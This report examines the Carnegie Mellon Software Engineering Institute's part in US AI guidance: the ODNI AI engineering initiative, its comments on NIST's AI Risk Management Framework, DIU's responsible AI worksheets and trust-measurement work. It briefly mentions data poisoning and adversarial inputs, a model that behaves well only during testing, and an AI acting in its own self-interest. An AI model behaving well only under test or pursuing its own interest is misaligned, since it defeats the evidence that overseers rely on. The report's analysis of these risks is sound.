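# The Carnegie Mellon Software Engineering Institute's role in US government AI guidance, standards and consortia

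## The Software Engineering Institute and the AI engineering initiative sponsored by US intelligence

The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) is a research center in Pittsburgh that Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) operates for the US Department of Defense. The department founded it in 1984 to bring engineering discipline to the way the military writes and buys software. Its staff now work on software, cybersecurity and artificial intelligence. Since 2020 they have argued that AI should become a branch of engineering, with products that people can test and show to be reliable, and they have taken that view to several federal bodies that write AI guidance. Their participation is easy to show, but their influence on what the agencies wrote is harder to establish and varies by agency.

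The Capability Maturity Model, an older SEI product, gives a sense of what success would look like. It rates a company's software work on five levels. At level 1, the company's processes are unpredictable and reactive. At level 5, the company analyzes the root causes of its defects and keeps improving. Government and defense buyers use the levels widely in software contracts, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *U.S. Military continues focus on software engineering for artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025), so anyone can check that the SEI's idea became part of binding documents.

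### A defense research center inside a university

The SEI is legally a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), which a university or nonprofit runs to do long-term research for a government sponsor. Under federal acquisition rules, its staff can see government plans and other companies' proprietary data that an ordinary contractor cannot. In return, the center must stay free of conflicts of interest, and it may not use its access to compete with private firms or bid against them for ordinary federal contracts. It can do research, build prototypes and give advice, but it cannot make policy. The sponsor decides what work belongs to the center's mission, and other agencies may pay for projects that fit that mission if the sponsor agrees. This is how an intelligence office could fund research at a Pentagon center.

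The Defense Department renewed the university's contract in June 2025 for another five years. Military & Aerospace Electronics put its value at $1.5 billion and described it as sole-source, meaning no other organization competed for it. The sum covers everything the SEI does, so it does not indicate the size of the AI program.

The SEI depends on one sponsor, but its papers are not themselves government policy. *Implementing Responsible, Human-Centered AI* (Smith 2022), a set of slides by the SEI researcher Carol Smith, carries the usual notice that the Defense Department funded the work, but that the views are the author's and not an official position "unless designated by other documentation." An SEI recommendation becomes federal guidance when an agency adopts it in a document of its own.

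People also confuse the SEI with the rest of the university. The SEI does not include Heinz College, CMU's school of public policy and information systems, or the Block Center for Technology and Society, a university center that studies how technology affects work and society. The phrase "AI engineering" also has more than one meaning at CMU. The SEI divides the field into three pillars, while William Sanders, the dean of engineering, named four in a 2023 keynote: engineering the AI mechanisms themselves, embedding AI in systems, using AI to redo the engineering process, and keeping to ethical constraints.

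Five federal offices recur in this account. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates the US intelligence agencies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, works on measurement and voluntary standards. NIST (2021) described its AI focus as measurement science, standards and tools for evaluation. In the Defense Department, the research and engineering office oversees defense research, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) buys and tests commercial technology, and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) leads the department's adoption of data and AI.

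### The initiative of October 2020

On October 14, 2020, the Software Engineering Institute (2020) announced that it would lead a national initiative in AI engineering for defense and national security, with funding and guidance from ODNI. It did not state the amount of funding. The SEI said that agencies often deployed AI quickly and that the results were difficult to replicate, verify and validate. It proposed to draw up a multiyear research roadmap and to produce tools, practices, processes and methods, and it invited outside organizations to join.

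The Defense Innovation Board had already called for developing AI engineering as a field in its report on AI principles, as the Software Engineering Institute pointed out. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, created by Congress, mentioned the joint ODNI–SEI effort in its recommendations for the second quarter of 2020 and expected it to help with an AI testing framework. The project was therefore known in Washington, and presumably agreed, months before the public announcement.

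The ideas also predated the announcement. In *The Beginnings of AI Engineering*, Gaston (2021) traced the three pillars (human-centered, scalable, and robust and secure) to a 2019 workshop on AI engineering for defense and national security. Matt Gaston ran the SEI's Emerging Technology Center when the ODNI initiative began, and he was already using the three labels in the October 2020 release. ODNI therefore probably paid to develop an existing scheme, though it also gave "guidance" and may have had some influence on the SEI.

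In July 2021 the SEI turned the effort into a permanent AI Division directed by Gaston, a former technical director of an analysis laboratory at the National Security Agency. In Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI Announces Establishment of AI Division, Names Director* (2021), SEI director Paul Nielsen compared the division's purpose with the institute's founding one and said the aim was to replace one-off, custom-built AI with repeatable and reliable programs. The division has kept its military focus, and in a September 2025 podcast notice the Software Engineering Institute (2025) described its researchers' job as delivering reliable and secure AI to "warfighters."

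### AI engineering, assurance and TEVV

Rachel Dzombak led the SEI's AI engineering work in 2021. *AI Engineering* (Dzombak, 2021) defined the discipline as a field of research and practice that combines software engineering, systems, computer science and human-centered design to build AI systems that meet human needs and achieve "mission outcomes." The case for a new discipline is that machine-learning models differ from traditional software. Programmers give traditional software explicit instructions and can check it part by part, and the same input gives the same output. A machine-learning model gets its behavior from data, and its inner workings are opaque, so engineers have to find out what it does by experiment.

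In slides from the same year, the Software Engineering Institute (2021) defined an AI-enabled system as a software system with one or more AI components, and still called disciplined software engineering and cybersecurity essential starting points. The SEI was less careful in its notice for an April 2021 webcast, where it cited "recent estimates" that around 85% of AI projects never get from concept to implementation, without giving a source (Software Engineering Institute, 2021). Projects can also fail to launch for lack of money or data, so the figure is weak evidence about whether the systems that do launch can be trusted.

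The SEI wants AI engineering to provide assurance, which is justified confidence, based on evidence, that a system will do what it should in its intended setting. Testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) provide that evidence. Testing means running the system under known conditions, and evaluation means judging the results against what the user needs. Verification means checking that the system meets its written requirements, while validation means checking that it works for its real purpose. For example, a program that finds trucks in aerial photographs might pass verification because it detects 95% of the trucks in a test set, as the contract requires, but fail validation because it performs poorly on the snowy scenes its users analyze.

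Gaston thought ordinary AI development left too little room for these checks. He showed a widely used diagram of how teams take a machine-learning model from data to deployment, and asked on slide after slide where TEVV was. He also argued for measuring more than accuracy, using the example of image segmentation, in which a model assigns every pixel of a picture to a category such as road or person. Pixel accuracy, the share of pixels labeled correctly, can be very high even when the model misses a pedestrian, who covers only a few pixels. Another measure, intersection over union, divides the area where the predicted and true regions overlap by the total area they cover, so a missed pedestrian scores zero for that region.

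### The three white papers

The SEI published a white paper on each pillar at the end of June 2021. Edwards (2021) reported in *Carnegie Mellon's SEI Unveils White Papers on 3 Pillars of AI Engineering* that the papers came out of the ODNI-sponsored initiative, and quoted Dzombak as saying that they "state the open questions we see in the field." The papers are research agendas, so the talks in which SEI staff presented the pillars are more useful for practices that a team could follow.

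**Human-centered AI.** This paper has three focus areas: understanding the context in which people will use a system and noticing when it changes, working out how people and machines should share tasks, and critical oversight. Its open questions are largely about change. Smith took three of them from the paper: how the person and the AI learn that the context has shifted, how they keep the purpose of an operation clear, and how they adapt. Van Deusen and Dzombak (2021), in *Human-Centered AI*, added that designers still needed guidelines on how much oversight a system requires. They did offer a rule for design. The team makes a human responsible for each critical decision, and builds the system so that people can appeal, override and reverse any significant decision the machine makes. Smith also set a goal for the operator, calibrated trust, which means relying on a system only as far as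 its abilities warrant. Too much trust leads to misuse and too little leads to disuse. (In 2023 the SEI and the Pentagon set up a center to measure it.)

**Robust and secure AI.** Here the focus areas are the robustness of AI components and whole systems, design against the security problems of modern AI, and tools for testing and analysis. Dzombak and Gaston both sorted the security problems by what an attacker gets the model to do. By corrupting the training data, the attacker makes it learn the wrong thing. Altered inputs make it do the wrong thing, and carefully chosen queries can make it reveal private data. A harder question is how to know before deployment that a model will hold up on data unlike its training set. One practice that helps is to check a classifier's calibration, that is, whether its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Formally, for every confidence level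 $p$,

$$P(\text{prediction is correct} \mid \text{stated confidence} = p) = p.$$

Engineers check a model's stated confidence by grouping its predictions by confidence level and counting the correct ones in each group. Of 1,000 predictions made with 90% confidence, about 900 should be right. If only 700 are, an operator who trusts the 90% figure will rely on the model too much. A model can pass this check on test data and fail in the field, so Gaston called for metrics that better reflect actual use.

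**Scalable AI.** The third paper covers the management of data and models at scale, the spread of AI development and deployment across a large organization, and algorithms and infrastructure that can grow. To illustrate the difficulty, Gaston cited OpenAI's 2018 estimate that the computation used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. He also pointed to the Black Hornet Nano, a hand-sized drone on which the military might want to run AI. How to fit capable models onto such hardware was an open question. This implies treating the choice of a model as a trade-off from the start. The team records the cost of training and running the model and the device's size, weight and power alongside accuracy, and rejects a more accurate model that the device cannot run.

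### How this differs from ethics principles and from work on extreme risks

The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles in February 2020, under which its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Assurance means gathering evidence that a particular system has the qualities such principles describe. For "governable," engineers might require that an operator can override the system, then test whether an operator under pressure actually manages to do so. The SEI's staff saw principles and assurance as complementary, and told teams to pair a checklist with whatever principles they had adopted. Some of the principles are hard to turn into tests. Engineers can measure error rates for different groups of people, for example, but they can't determine by measurement alone which differences are inequitable.

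The SEI's approach is further from research on extreme risks, such as advanced AI escaping human control, although the two share much technical ground. Gaston compared his pillars with a list of safety problems that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues had published two months earlier: robustness, monitoring, alignment and external safety. He also quoted their view that past engineering practice is not enough for safe machine learning, since it supported his case for a new discipline. But assurance starts when someone specifies an intended use, and engineers then collect evidence that the system is fit for it. People who worry about extreme risks worry mostly about what nobody intended, such as dangerous abilities that no customer asked for or a model that behaves well only during testing. Evidence of fitness for one use does not settle those worries, and a general-purpose model has no single use.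 Still, the SEI's approach has the practical advantage that a procurement officer can put it in a contract now.

### The 2023 workshop

On June 20 and 21, 2023, the SEI brought its agenda to a wider group of agencies by co-hosting a workshop at the National Science Foundation with a working group of NITRD, the program that coordinates federal research on networking and information technology. About 70 people attended from research funders, laboratories, operating agencies and companies. According to NITRD's *U.S. Leadership in Software Engineering & AI Engineering* (2024), the participants agreed that AI was changing every stage of software development and that it was hard to know how far to trust the output of generative AI. They called for redefining software engineering and for AI literacy across the workforce. They also warned that AI tools can hide trade-offs between what software does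 and how safe and secure it is.

Much of this matches what the SEI had been arguing, but that is weak evidence that the agencies had come to agree with it. The organizers, Anita Carleton and Forrest Shull, worked at the SEI, its staff led all three sessions, and the participants started from an SEI study of research priorities in software engineering. The agencies' reports of their own problems are more informative. In the session on security and law enforcement missions, speakers complained that AI terminology and assurance frameworks were unclear. Participants also reported that aerospace had no widely accepted assurance plans. Nearly three years into the national initiative, federal users were still asking for the kind of thing it had set out to supply.

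### Did ODNI use the work?

ODNI funded the initiative and helped guide it, and the commission's 2020 recommendations show that other advisers noticed it, but none of this amounts to adoption. The 2020 announcement did not commit ODNI to any directive or standard. The white papers were lists of questions, which an agency can fund research on but can hardly write into a rule. ODNI's own AI ethics principles date from July 2020, so they cannot be based on papers from 2021.

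Carnegie Mellon University's *Renewed Mission*, published when the contract was renewed in 2025, lists the SEI's achievements over 40 years. Two of them are contributions to Pentagon programs, one for buying software and one for certifying the cybersecurity of defense suppliers. On AI, the university credits the SEI with helping to establish a discipline and with leading the national initiative, but it names no intelligence-community policy that resulted from either. A later ODNI standard on AI assurance could still draw on the SEI's work. Proving this would take a citation or an SEI author on the document, since shared words such as "robust" and "human-centered" are widely used in the field. The SEI's and the university's accounts of the initiative contain no such evidence.

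## What the SEI asked NIST to put in the AI Risk Management Framework

The SEI commented twice on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a voluntary guide for organizations that build, buy or use AI. The SEI's influence is easier to check at NIST than in the intelligence community because NIST published the comments and every full draft, so anyone can compare the SEI's requests with the next version.

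### How NIST wrote the framework

Congress directed NIST to produce the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. NIST began in 2021 with a request for information on 12 topics. It drew on the responses in its *Taxonomy of AI Risk* (2021) that October and released a concept paper in December. NIST released the first full draft, *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), on March 17, 2022, and promised in its notice of the draft to incorporate comments received by April 29 into a second one. It released the second draft, also titled *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), on August 18, and completed the framework in January 2023 with *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023).

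The core of version 1.0 is a list of 72 outcomes that an organization should aim for, sorted under four functions. Govern covers the policies, assignment of responsibility and culture that the other three functions depend on. Under Map, the organization works out what the system is for, who will use it and whom it could harm, and makes a first decision on whether to go ahead. Measure covers testing before deployment and during use. Under Manage, the organization decides what to do about the risks it has found, which can mean reducing a risk, passing it to someone else, accepting it, or switching the system off. NIST leaves it to the organization, or to whatever law applies, to decide how much risk is too much.

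### The September 2021 submission

*Comments on NIST AI RMF RFI* (2021) responded to 10 of NIST's 12 topics. Dzombak and Ramayya Krishnan wrote it with Carol Smith, Brett Tucker and Nathan VanHoudnos. It went out on the SEI's letterhead but was not purely the institute's work, because Krishnan was dean of Heinz College, which is not part of the SEI. The copyright line names him separately from the university.

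The SEI's main argument was that organizations should consider the whole AI system and stop tracing single causes to single effects. In ordinary engineering, the analyst has a fairly stable description of the system and can apply statistics and decision theory to it. An AI system changes both its state (what it is doing at the moment) and its structure (how its parts connect), at different speeds. For example, a system that stores knowledge as a graph may learn a new link between two concepts, and someone then has to judge the link's risks before accepting it. Fixing one risk can also create another. The SEI expected that AI systems would need human oversight to handle broad sets of risks for perhaps another five to ten years.

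They also wanted NIST to be less specific about trust. NIST had proposed a list of characteristics of trustworthy AI, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. Dzombak and colleagues suggested four groups instead:

- performance, which covers accuracy;
- deployment, which covers reliability, robustness, safety and resilience;
- adversarial characteristics, meaning security, privacy and harm from misuse;
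- usability, under which they put explainability, interpretability and the mitigation of harmful bias.

Bias is an odd fit for the last group, since a system can be pleasant to use and still be unfair. But the reason for grouping was sensible. If a framework uses the term "performance", engineers can choose a better measure than accuracy, such as mean average precision for an object detector, which accounts for both missed objects and false alarms.

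Several requests concerned the organization more than its AI. The SEI asked whether the organization had a documented risk appetite statement, which sets out how much risk it will take on in pursuit of its goals. Without one, the SEI argued, people might have reason to distrust the organization's AI even if the AI had many of the right characteristics. The SEI also proposed criteria like those of a maturity model, a type of scale it was well known for, so that organizations could rate principles such as accountability consistently. One such criterion might be whether a governance document assigns accountability by role.

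The SEI mostly agreed with NIST's existing plans for enterprise risk management, the practice of weighing all of an organization's risks together. It added recruiting skilled staff to the list of connected risks and asked for guidance by field, since an AI that looks for faults in a power grid raises very different problems from one that informs criminal sentencing. It also recommended its own method, OCTAVE FORTE. NIST had proposed the link to enterprise risk management before the SEI endorsed it, and kept it in every version of the framework. The framework does not name OCTAVE FORTE.

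### Sixteen comments on the first draft

The April 2022 response is more useful for tracing influence because the SEI's staff were now commenting on actual text. Deffenbaugh and Tucker (2022) and three colleagues sent 16 numbered comments, most with a suggested change. Thirteen of the comments came from staff of CERT, the SEI's cybersecurity arm, and three from the new AI Division. The comments are not organized around the three pillars of AI engineering.

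Shing-hon Lau made four of the comments. He asked NIST to assess the whole AI system, not only the machine-learning model inside it, and to add a subsection on how systems drift as they keep learning after deployment. He wanted usability listed as a separate characteristic, because an operator who cannot follow a badly designed screen gets little benefit from an explainable model. He also asked about people who are unable or unwilling to interact with an AI, such as someone without a computer when a service is available only through a webpage.

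Carrie Gardner objected to the heading "Resilience or ML Security." She wrote that security covers more than the machine-learning model, and that resilience should be treated separately because it is the ability to withstand disruption from any source. Brett Tucker thought a casual reader might mistake the new document for an update of NIST's older, widely used Risk Management Framework for information systems, so he suggested retitling it "A Framework for Managing AI Risk."

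Two of the comments conflict. In the first, Grant Deffenbaugh asked what happens "if the AI were to start acting in its own self-interest," and when an AI might be intelligent enough to gain rights. He suggested no wording, but asked for NIST's thoughts and offered to work with it on answers. In comment 15, Carol Smith proposed a definition of AI that excluded general AI and sentient technology, on the grounds that neither was possible with current capabilities.

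Researchers affiliated with the University of California, Berkeley, instead asked NIST to cover catastrophic risks. The March draft did not use the word "catastrophic." In the August draft, NIST wrote that where "catastrophic risks are present," development and deployment should stop safely until people can sufficiently mitigate the risks, and version 1.0 has nearly the same passage. NIST moved toward the Berkeley request and did not adopt Smith's exclusion, though two other groups that work on the dangers of advanced AI, the Future of Life Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI, also commented on the March draft.

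### Errors in the model and errors in the system

Lau's point about systems is the most technical of the 16 and probably the most important for testing. He described a working AI system as a pipeline in which sensors collect data, software cleans it, the model produces an output, and further software or a person turns the output into a decision. Fixed rules at any stage can make the result better or worse than the model would produce alone.

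Here is an illustrative example with invented numbers. An electricity company uses a model to read meters from customers' photographs. In a test on 1,000 photographs the model gets 80 readings wrong, an error rate of 8%. The company then adds a simple rule: if a reading is lower than last month's, or implies three times the customer's usual consumption, the software sends the photograph to a clerk. Suppose the rule catches 60 of the 80 wrong readings and also stops 30 of the 920 correct ones. The software accepts the remaining 910 readings, of which 20 are wrong, so the error rate among accepted readings is about 2.2%. In general, if the model's error rate is $e$, the rule catches a share $c$ of the wrong outputs and it stops a share $f$ of the right ones, then

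$$\text{error rate after the rule} = \frac{e(1-c)}{e(1-c) + (1-e)(1-f)}.$$

With $e = 0.08$, $c = 0.75$ and $f = 30/920$, this gives 0.022. The model is as good as before, so an assessor who tested only the model would still report 8% and might reject a system that is good enough for billing.

A test of the model alone would also miss two problems. If the company changes its phone app to compress the photographs more heavily, the model may start to fail on images unlike those in its test, even though nobody has changed the model. The rule also means the clerk now has 90 photographs to read, and a clerk with too many may start approving them without looking.

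### Eight requests through three versions

The table tracks eight SEI requests across the full drafts. All date from April 2022 except the maturity criteria, which the SEI proposed in September 2021.

| SEI request | First draft (March 2022) | Second draft (August 2022) | Version 1.0 (January 2023) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the system, not only the model | Accuracy and reliability describe the model | Robustness describes the system, but reliability still describes "model operation" | Reliability describes "AI system operation" | Adopted |
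| Add a subsection on drift | A remark that risks may grow as systems evolve | Outdated training data joins a list of AI risks | Monitoring of the system and its components in use, but no subsection | Partly adopted |
| Separate security from resilience | "Resilience or ML Security" | "Related but distinct," under one heading | The same, with a broader meaning for resilience | Partly adopted |
| Discuss people who cannot or will not use an AI system | Absent | A sentence on disability and the digital divide, under fairness | Sentence kept and extended | Partly adopted |
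| Name usability as a characteristic | Absent | Absent | Absent | Not adopted |
| Change the title | Original title | Unchanged | Unchanged | Not adopted |
| Exclude general AI from the definition | No exclusion | New definition, no exclusion | Nearly the same definition | Not adopted |
| Supply maturity-model criteria | No tiers, but an invitation to comment on them | No tiers | No tiers | Not adopted |

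NIST's move from model to system went beyond one definition. Lau had suggested that NIST could distinguish between evaluating a model and evaluating a system, and NIST did this for testing in an appendix to the August draft. There, teams validate the model while building it, then validate the system and its integration when they put it into use. NIST also moved toward Gardner's view of resilience in stages. In August it described resilience as the ability to recover from "an attack," and in January as the ability to recover from "an unexpected adverse event," which is close to her point that disruption need not come from an enemy.

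NIST's refusal to add maturity criteria is the most telling of its refusals, since these were the SEI's specialty. In its December 2021 concept paper, NIST had considered "implementation tiers," levels that describe how fully an organization applies a framework. It left them out of the March draft but said it might restore them if people found them helpful. None of the SEI's 16 comments asked NIST to restore them. Version 1.0 lets an organization find gaps by comparing a profile of its current practice with a target profile, but it provides no common scale for comparing organizations.

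Some smaller requests had mixed results. In both drafts NIST listed determining an organization's risk tolerances as an outcome, and in version 1.0 it changed the wording to "determined and documented," much as the SEI had wanted for risk appetite in 2021. But NIST added "documented" to many other outcomes at the same time. Gardner had warned that intellectual property rights might make transparency unachievable in some cases. NIST kept transparency as a characteristic, and in version 1.0 told organizations to consider the need to protect proprietary information. The SEI had also asked NIST to add "enhance, exploit, and share" to the possible responses to risk, so that organizations would weigh opportunities as well as threats. NIST included sharing in both drafts but dropped it from the final list, and never listed the other two.

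### Other possible causes

It isn't clear that the SEI caused either change, because other commenters made the same requests. NIST's *Comments on the 1st Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) has about 90 entries, including ones from Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, the Pentagon's Joint AI Center and Germany's federal office for information security. The consultancy Avanade asked for a clear distinction between security and resilience in its notes on NIST's March draft. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs federally funded research centers, asked for examples of the challenges facing small and medium-sized organizations, as Tucker did. The August draft added only that the challenges depend on an organization's "capabilities and resources."

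International standards may also have prompted the changes. In the August draft, NIST replaced its own definitions of reliability and robustness with quotations from a 2022 technical specification by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, and adapted its account of resilience from the same document. For its new definition of an AI system, it cited the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and another ISO/IEC standard. Those texts may have influenced the shift from models to systems as much as Lau did. In version 1.0, NIST credited the workshops, meetings and written comments together, without saying whose input led to which changes.

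Avanade's comments on the August draft show what stronger evidence of influence would look like. Avanade questioned the words "new markets" in a list of benefits, and NIST removed them from version 1.0. It could not see how "proxy development" was a limitation in processes, and NIST replaced the phrase. It also pointed out that a security example need not be limited to data, because the integrity and availability of the system matter too, and NIST added the system. Three edits at the exact places one reviewer marked are hard to dismiss as coincidence, though any one of them could be. The SEI's closest match is Gardner's request to drop "ML" from "ML security," which NIST did while rewriting the whole passage. NIST reorganized its chapter on trustworthiness so thoroughly between March and August that comments on particular lines left few traces, whoever sent them.

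The SEI's strongest claim to influence is therefore that it was one of several parties that pushed NIST toward testing whole systems. Its claim to have influenced the sentence about access is weaker. Lau's webpage example is close to what NIST wrote about the digital divide, but NIST also mentioned disability and did not add the broader discussion he requested of externalities, meaning side effects on people outside the transaction.

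### The framework in late 2026

Version 1.0 is still the published framework, and Carnegie Mellon has since worked with NIST on applying it. NIST had planned a formal review by 2028, but it now states in a notice above *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the web edition of the framework's trustworthiness chapter, that a revised version is in progress. The text below the notice still describes reliability as a property of the system and security and resilience as distinct characteristics, and it still includes the sentence on access.

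That sentence may be the most politically vulnerable of the three. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework, and NIST discusses access under the heading of fairness. The focus on systems faces no such opposition. It also suits general-purpose models, which companies now build into many products, because the same model can be safe in one product and unsafe in another, depending on the rules and people around it.

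## How the SEI helped write and test Pentagon AI guidance

The SEI was one of about 90 commenters at NIST, but it had a more direct role at the Pentagon, its sponsor. SEI staff helped draft one set of AI guidelines, tested another with contractors, and coordinated a center for measuring trust in AI weapons. The SEI's contribution is easy to see in the 2021 guidelines but much harder to find in the main test manual the Pentagon issued in September 2025.

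### From five principles to a list of tasks

The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI did not start with the SEI. The Defense Innovation Board, an advisory panel, recommended a set to the Secretary of Defense in 2019. According to the Defense Innovation Board's *DIB AI Principles supporting document*, it had consulted philosophers, human rights experts, venture capitalists and defense officials, among others. The department adopted its five principles in February 2020. The official wording, which Smith (2022), in *DoD Responsible AI (RAI) Strategy and Implementation Pathway*, reproduced in full, comes to roughly this:

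- **Responsible:** staff use appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for the AI they build and use.
- **Equitable:** the department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
- **Traceable:** the relevant staff understand the technology and can audit its methods, data and documentation.
- **Reliable:** each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within them.
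- **Governable:** people can detect unintended consequences and switch off a system that misbehaves.

The "reliable" principle is already close to a test plan, but "responsible" is much further from one because engineers can't tell from the word "appropriate" how much care is enough. In the MITRE report *Exploratory Questions for Artificial Intelligence Trust Engineering*, Dorton and Stanley (2023) found such top-down principles difficult to put into practice. They instead collected real incidents in which people had gained or lost trust in AI and turned them into questions for developers. DIU, the Pentagon's office for commercial technology, had also chosen to use questions, but it started from the principles.

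### DIU's guidelines and the SEI's part in them

DIU began the work in March 2020 and published its Responsible AI Guidelines in November 2021. Jared Dunnmon, the technical director of its AI portfolio, told Vergun that his team had spent 18 months working with SEI researchers and had also consulted companies, academics and other officials (*Defense Innovation Unit Publishes 'Responsible AI Guidelines'*). In a podcast notice two months later, the Software Engineering Institute (2022) named Carol Smith and Alexandrea Van Deusen as the staff who had helped.

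DIU and the SEI both describe the same collaboration, so the SEI's role here is better documented than in its work for ODNI or NIST. Neither account shows which sentences the SEI wrote, so it can claim part of the credit for the guidelines but not for any particular question in them.

The guidelines apply only to DIU's own programs. They consist of worksheets for planning, development and deployment, which the vendor, the military customer and DIU's program manager work through together. DIU teaches the method with a fictional pizza delivery drone. The same drone can illustrate all three phases, using details invented for this report.

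In planning, the team defines the task and decides how to measure success, perhaps by comparing the share of pizzas that reach the right address with the share for human drivers. It asks who owns the map data and who will be accountable for the system. It also works out who could get hurt, such as a pedestrian hit by a falling drone, and how the company would ground the fleet or return to an earlier version of the software.

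During development, the team asks how someone might manipulate the data or the outputs, for example by painting a fake landing marker on a roof. It decides who may approve changes to the model and how to audit it. It also looks for unintended bias. If the drone finds suburban lawns more easily than apartment courtyards, people in apartments will get worse service.

After deployment, the team keeps checking that the original assumptions hold. Snow may cover the landing markers in January, and the share of correct deliveries may fall from 97% to 80%. The planning worksheet should already list who stops the flights, which turns the principle "governable" into something a person can carry out.

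### What DIU learned from 11 vendors

Eleven vendors with active Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) prototypes tried the guidelines in 2022. According to DIU's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence 2022 in Review*, each worksheet took roughly two to six hours, and longer for risky projects. Some first answers were too short for DIU to judge whether a program complied. One vendor did not want to reveal how it checked for bias because it feared exposing its algorithm. It agreed after DIU promised confidentiality and asked only for a description of the metrics, not the source code.

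The worksheets took a lot of expert time. Each project had a program manager, a technical expert and support from a dedicated responsible AI team. DIU admitted that it was fortunate to have them, so an ordinary program office might find the worksheets much harder to use.

Monitoring after deployment was the most serious weakness. The department often lacked both the staff and the tools to check on a vendor's system, so it relied on vendors to monitor themselves. Military customers rarely budgeted for this monitoring. DIU knew of no one in the defense establishment who had audited a deployed AI system. This matters because the SEI's idea of assurance depends on evidence from where people use the system.

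DIU saw a correlation between how well vendors understood responsible AI and how well they performed, but it gave no figures, and good engineers may be better at both. John Stockton, a co-founder of the software company Quantifind, had told Vergun that the guidelines helped to catch "potentially show-stopping issues" early, but his company was a DIU vendor. According to DIU, completing the process meant that a team had raised and documented its problems, not that it had solved them. The guidelines thus produced records that a tester could use, but they did not provide assurance.

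### Did the SEI write the Responsible AI Toolkit?

CDAO, the Pentagon's chief AI office, took over the department-wide effort. It led the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway of June 2022, whose six tenets include warfighter trust and requirements validation. In slides from that year, Smith wrote that the SEI's AI Division was "supporting CDAO with multiple workplans," but did not describe the plans.

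CDAO's Responsible AI Toolkit is a website that leads project teams through an assessment called SHIELD. The site also includes the Defense AI Guide on Risk, which asks teams to consider social, technological, operational, political, economic and sustainability factors. On November 30, 2023, contractors who wanted to work with CDAO tried the site in a session with slides from the Software Engineering Institute, *Responsible AI* (2023).

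The contractors imagined they were bidding to build one of four systems. One would recognize hostile forces in a war zone, and the others would screen job applicants, help set health insurance rates or answer questions about veterans' benefits. Each group spent 15 minutes on possible problems, then went through the part of SHIELD about development and acquisition. The slides ended with questions about what was most helpful, what would stop people from using the site and what they wanted CDAO to add.

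This is user testing, the only work on the toolkit that the slides document. The SEI may have drafted parts of the toolkit under its workplans, but neither set of slides contains that claim. Lessons from the worksheets that Smith and Van Deusen worked on could also easily have reached the toolkit through DIU, which sat on the CDAO-led council that was putting responsible AI into practice. In its 2022 review, DIU had asked for a lightweight tool to screen projects by risk, preferably from CDAO.

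### A center for calibrated trust

In 2023 the SEI and the Pentagon's research and engineering office set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE). Kim Sablon, the Pentagon official who sponsored it, told DefenseScoop (*Pentagon to launch pilot focused on 'calibrated trust' in AI*) that she wanted standards companies could follow and a common way to provide evidence for assurance. The pilot had about $20 million, and the SEI would coordinate partners inside and outside the department. Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI and DOD Center To Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems*, published in April 2024, described CaTE as the first such hub under a nongovernmental organization and acknowledged that there was no established standard for measuring calibrated trust.

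The concept of calibrated trust is older than the center. Lee and See argued in *Trust in automation* (2004) that automation often causes problems because people do not rely on it appropriately. Trust is the operator's attitude, while trustworthiness is a property of the system. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) describes calibration as the match between the two.

An example with invented numbers shows why this is hard to measure. Suppose a system labels vehicles as friendly or hostile and gets 80 of every 100 right. An operator who accepts 98 of the labels trusts it too much, and one who accepts 40 wastes much of what it can do. It might seem that a well-calibrated operator would accept 80. But if $a$ is the system's accuracy, $h$ the share of correct labels that the operator accepts and $f$ the share of wrong labels that the operator accepts, then

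$$\text{acceptance rate} = ah + (1-a)f.$$

An operator who accepts labels at random, with $h = f = 0.8$, accepts 64 correct labels and 16 wrong ones. An operator who has learned that the system performs poorly in dust, with $h = 0.95$ and $f = 0.2$, accepts 76 correct labels and 4 wrong ones. Both accept 80% of the labels, which matches the system's accuracy, but the first accepts four times as many errors. A useful test therefore records which outputs people accept as well as how many. It must also account for the consequences of errors, since an operator who might fire on a friendly vehicle has good reason to accept fewer than 80%.

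### Measuring soldiers' trust

An Army laboratory did some of CaTE's measurement work. For *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) collected data from 114 soldiers at six events, ranging from a tabletop war game to live fire with an armed drone and an armed four-legged robot. They thought existing trust questionnaires were a poor fit, because most of the data behind them came from civilians or from young service members with little experience. In their own survey, they asked soldiers to compare the AI with a "battle buddy" at tasks such as staying concealed, giving covering fire and not shooting friendly troops.

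The survey did not work well. The researchers ran a factor analysis, which looks for groups of answers that rise and fall together, on data from 67 participants across three events. If the survey measured trust, the groups should have matched recognizable parts of it. Three of the four groups made some sense: whether the device follows the mission plan, whether it is dangerous, and how it compares with a soldier. The fourth contained positive questions about trust but ran in the opposite direction from the one expected. Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that this version "may not be a clear measure of trust," and partly blamed questions that were confusing or asked two things at once.

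Another part of the program came closer to testing whether soldiers' trust was calibrated. Eighteen soldiers used the drone in three groups, and its success rate differed between the groups. If their trust was calibrated, soldiers with a less successful drone should have trusted it less. The exercise ended when all three drones broke, and the team published before it had finished analyzing the data.

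Trustworthiness needs different measures, and MITRE proposed some to the Pentagon's office for developmental testing, which is done while a system is still in development. In *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, Pomales and Charnetzki (2025) scored developers' choices and used the scores to plan tests. Their requirements checklist has 14 items. For example, if the developers have defined the hardware's limits, testers test up to those limits, and if not, they run the hardware until it fails.

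They used NIST's definitions, which they said the department now follows. NIST's definition of trustworthiness comes from information security and covers the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, so a drone could meet it and still be bad at telling a truck from a tank.

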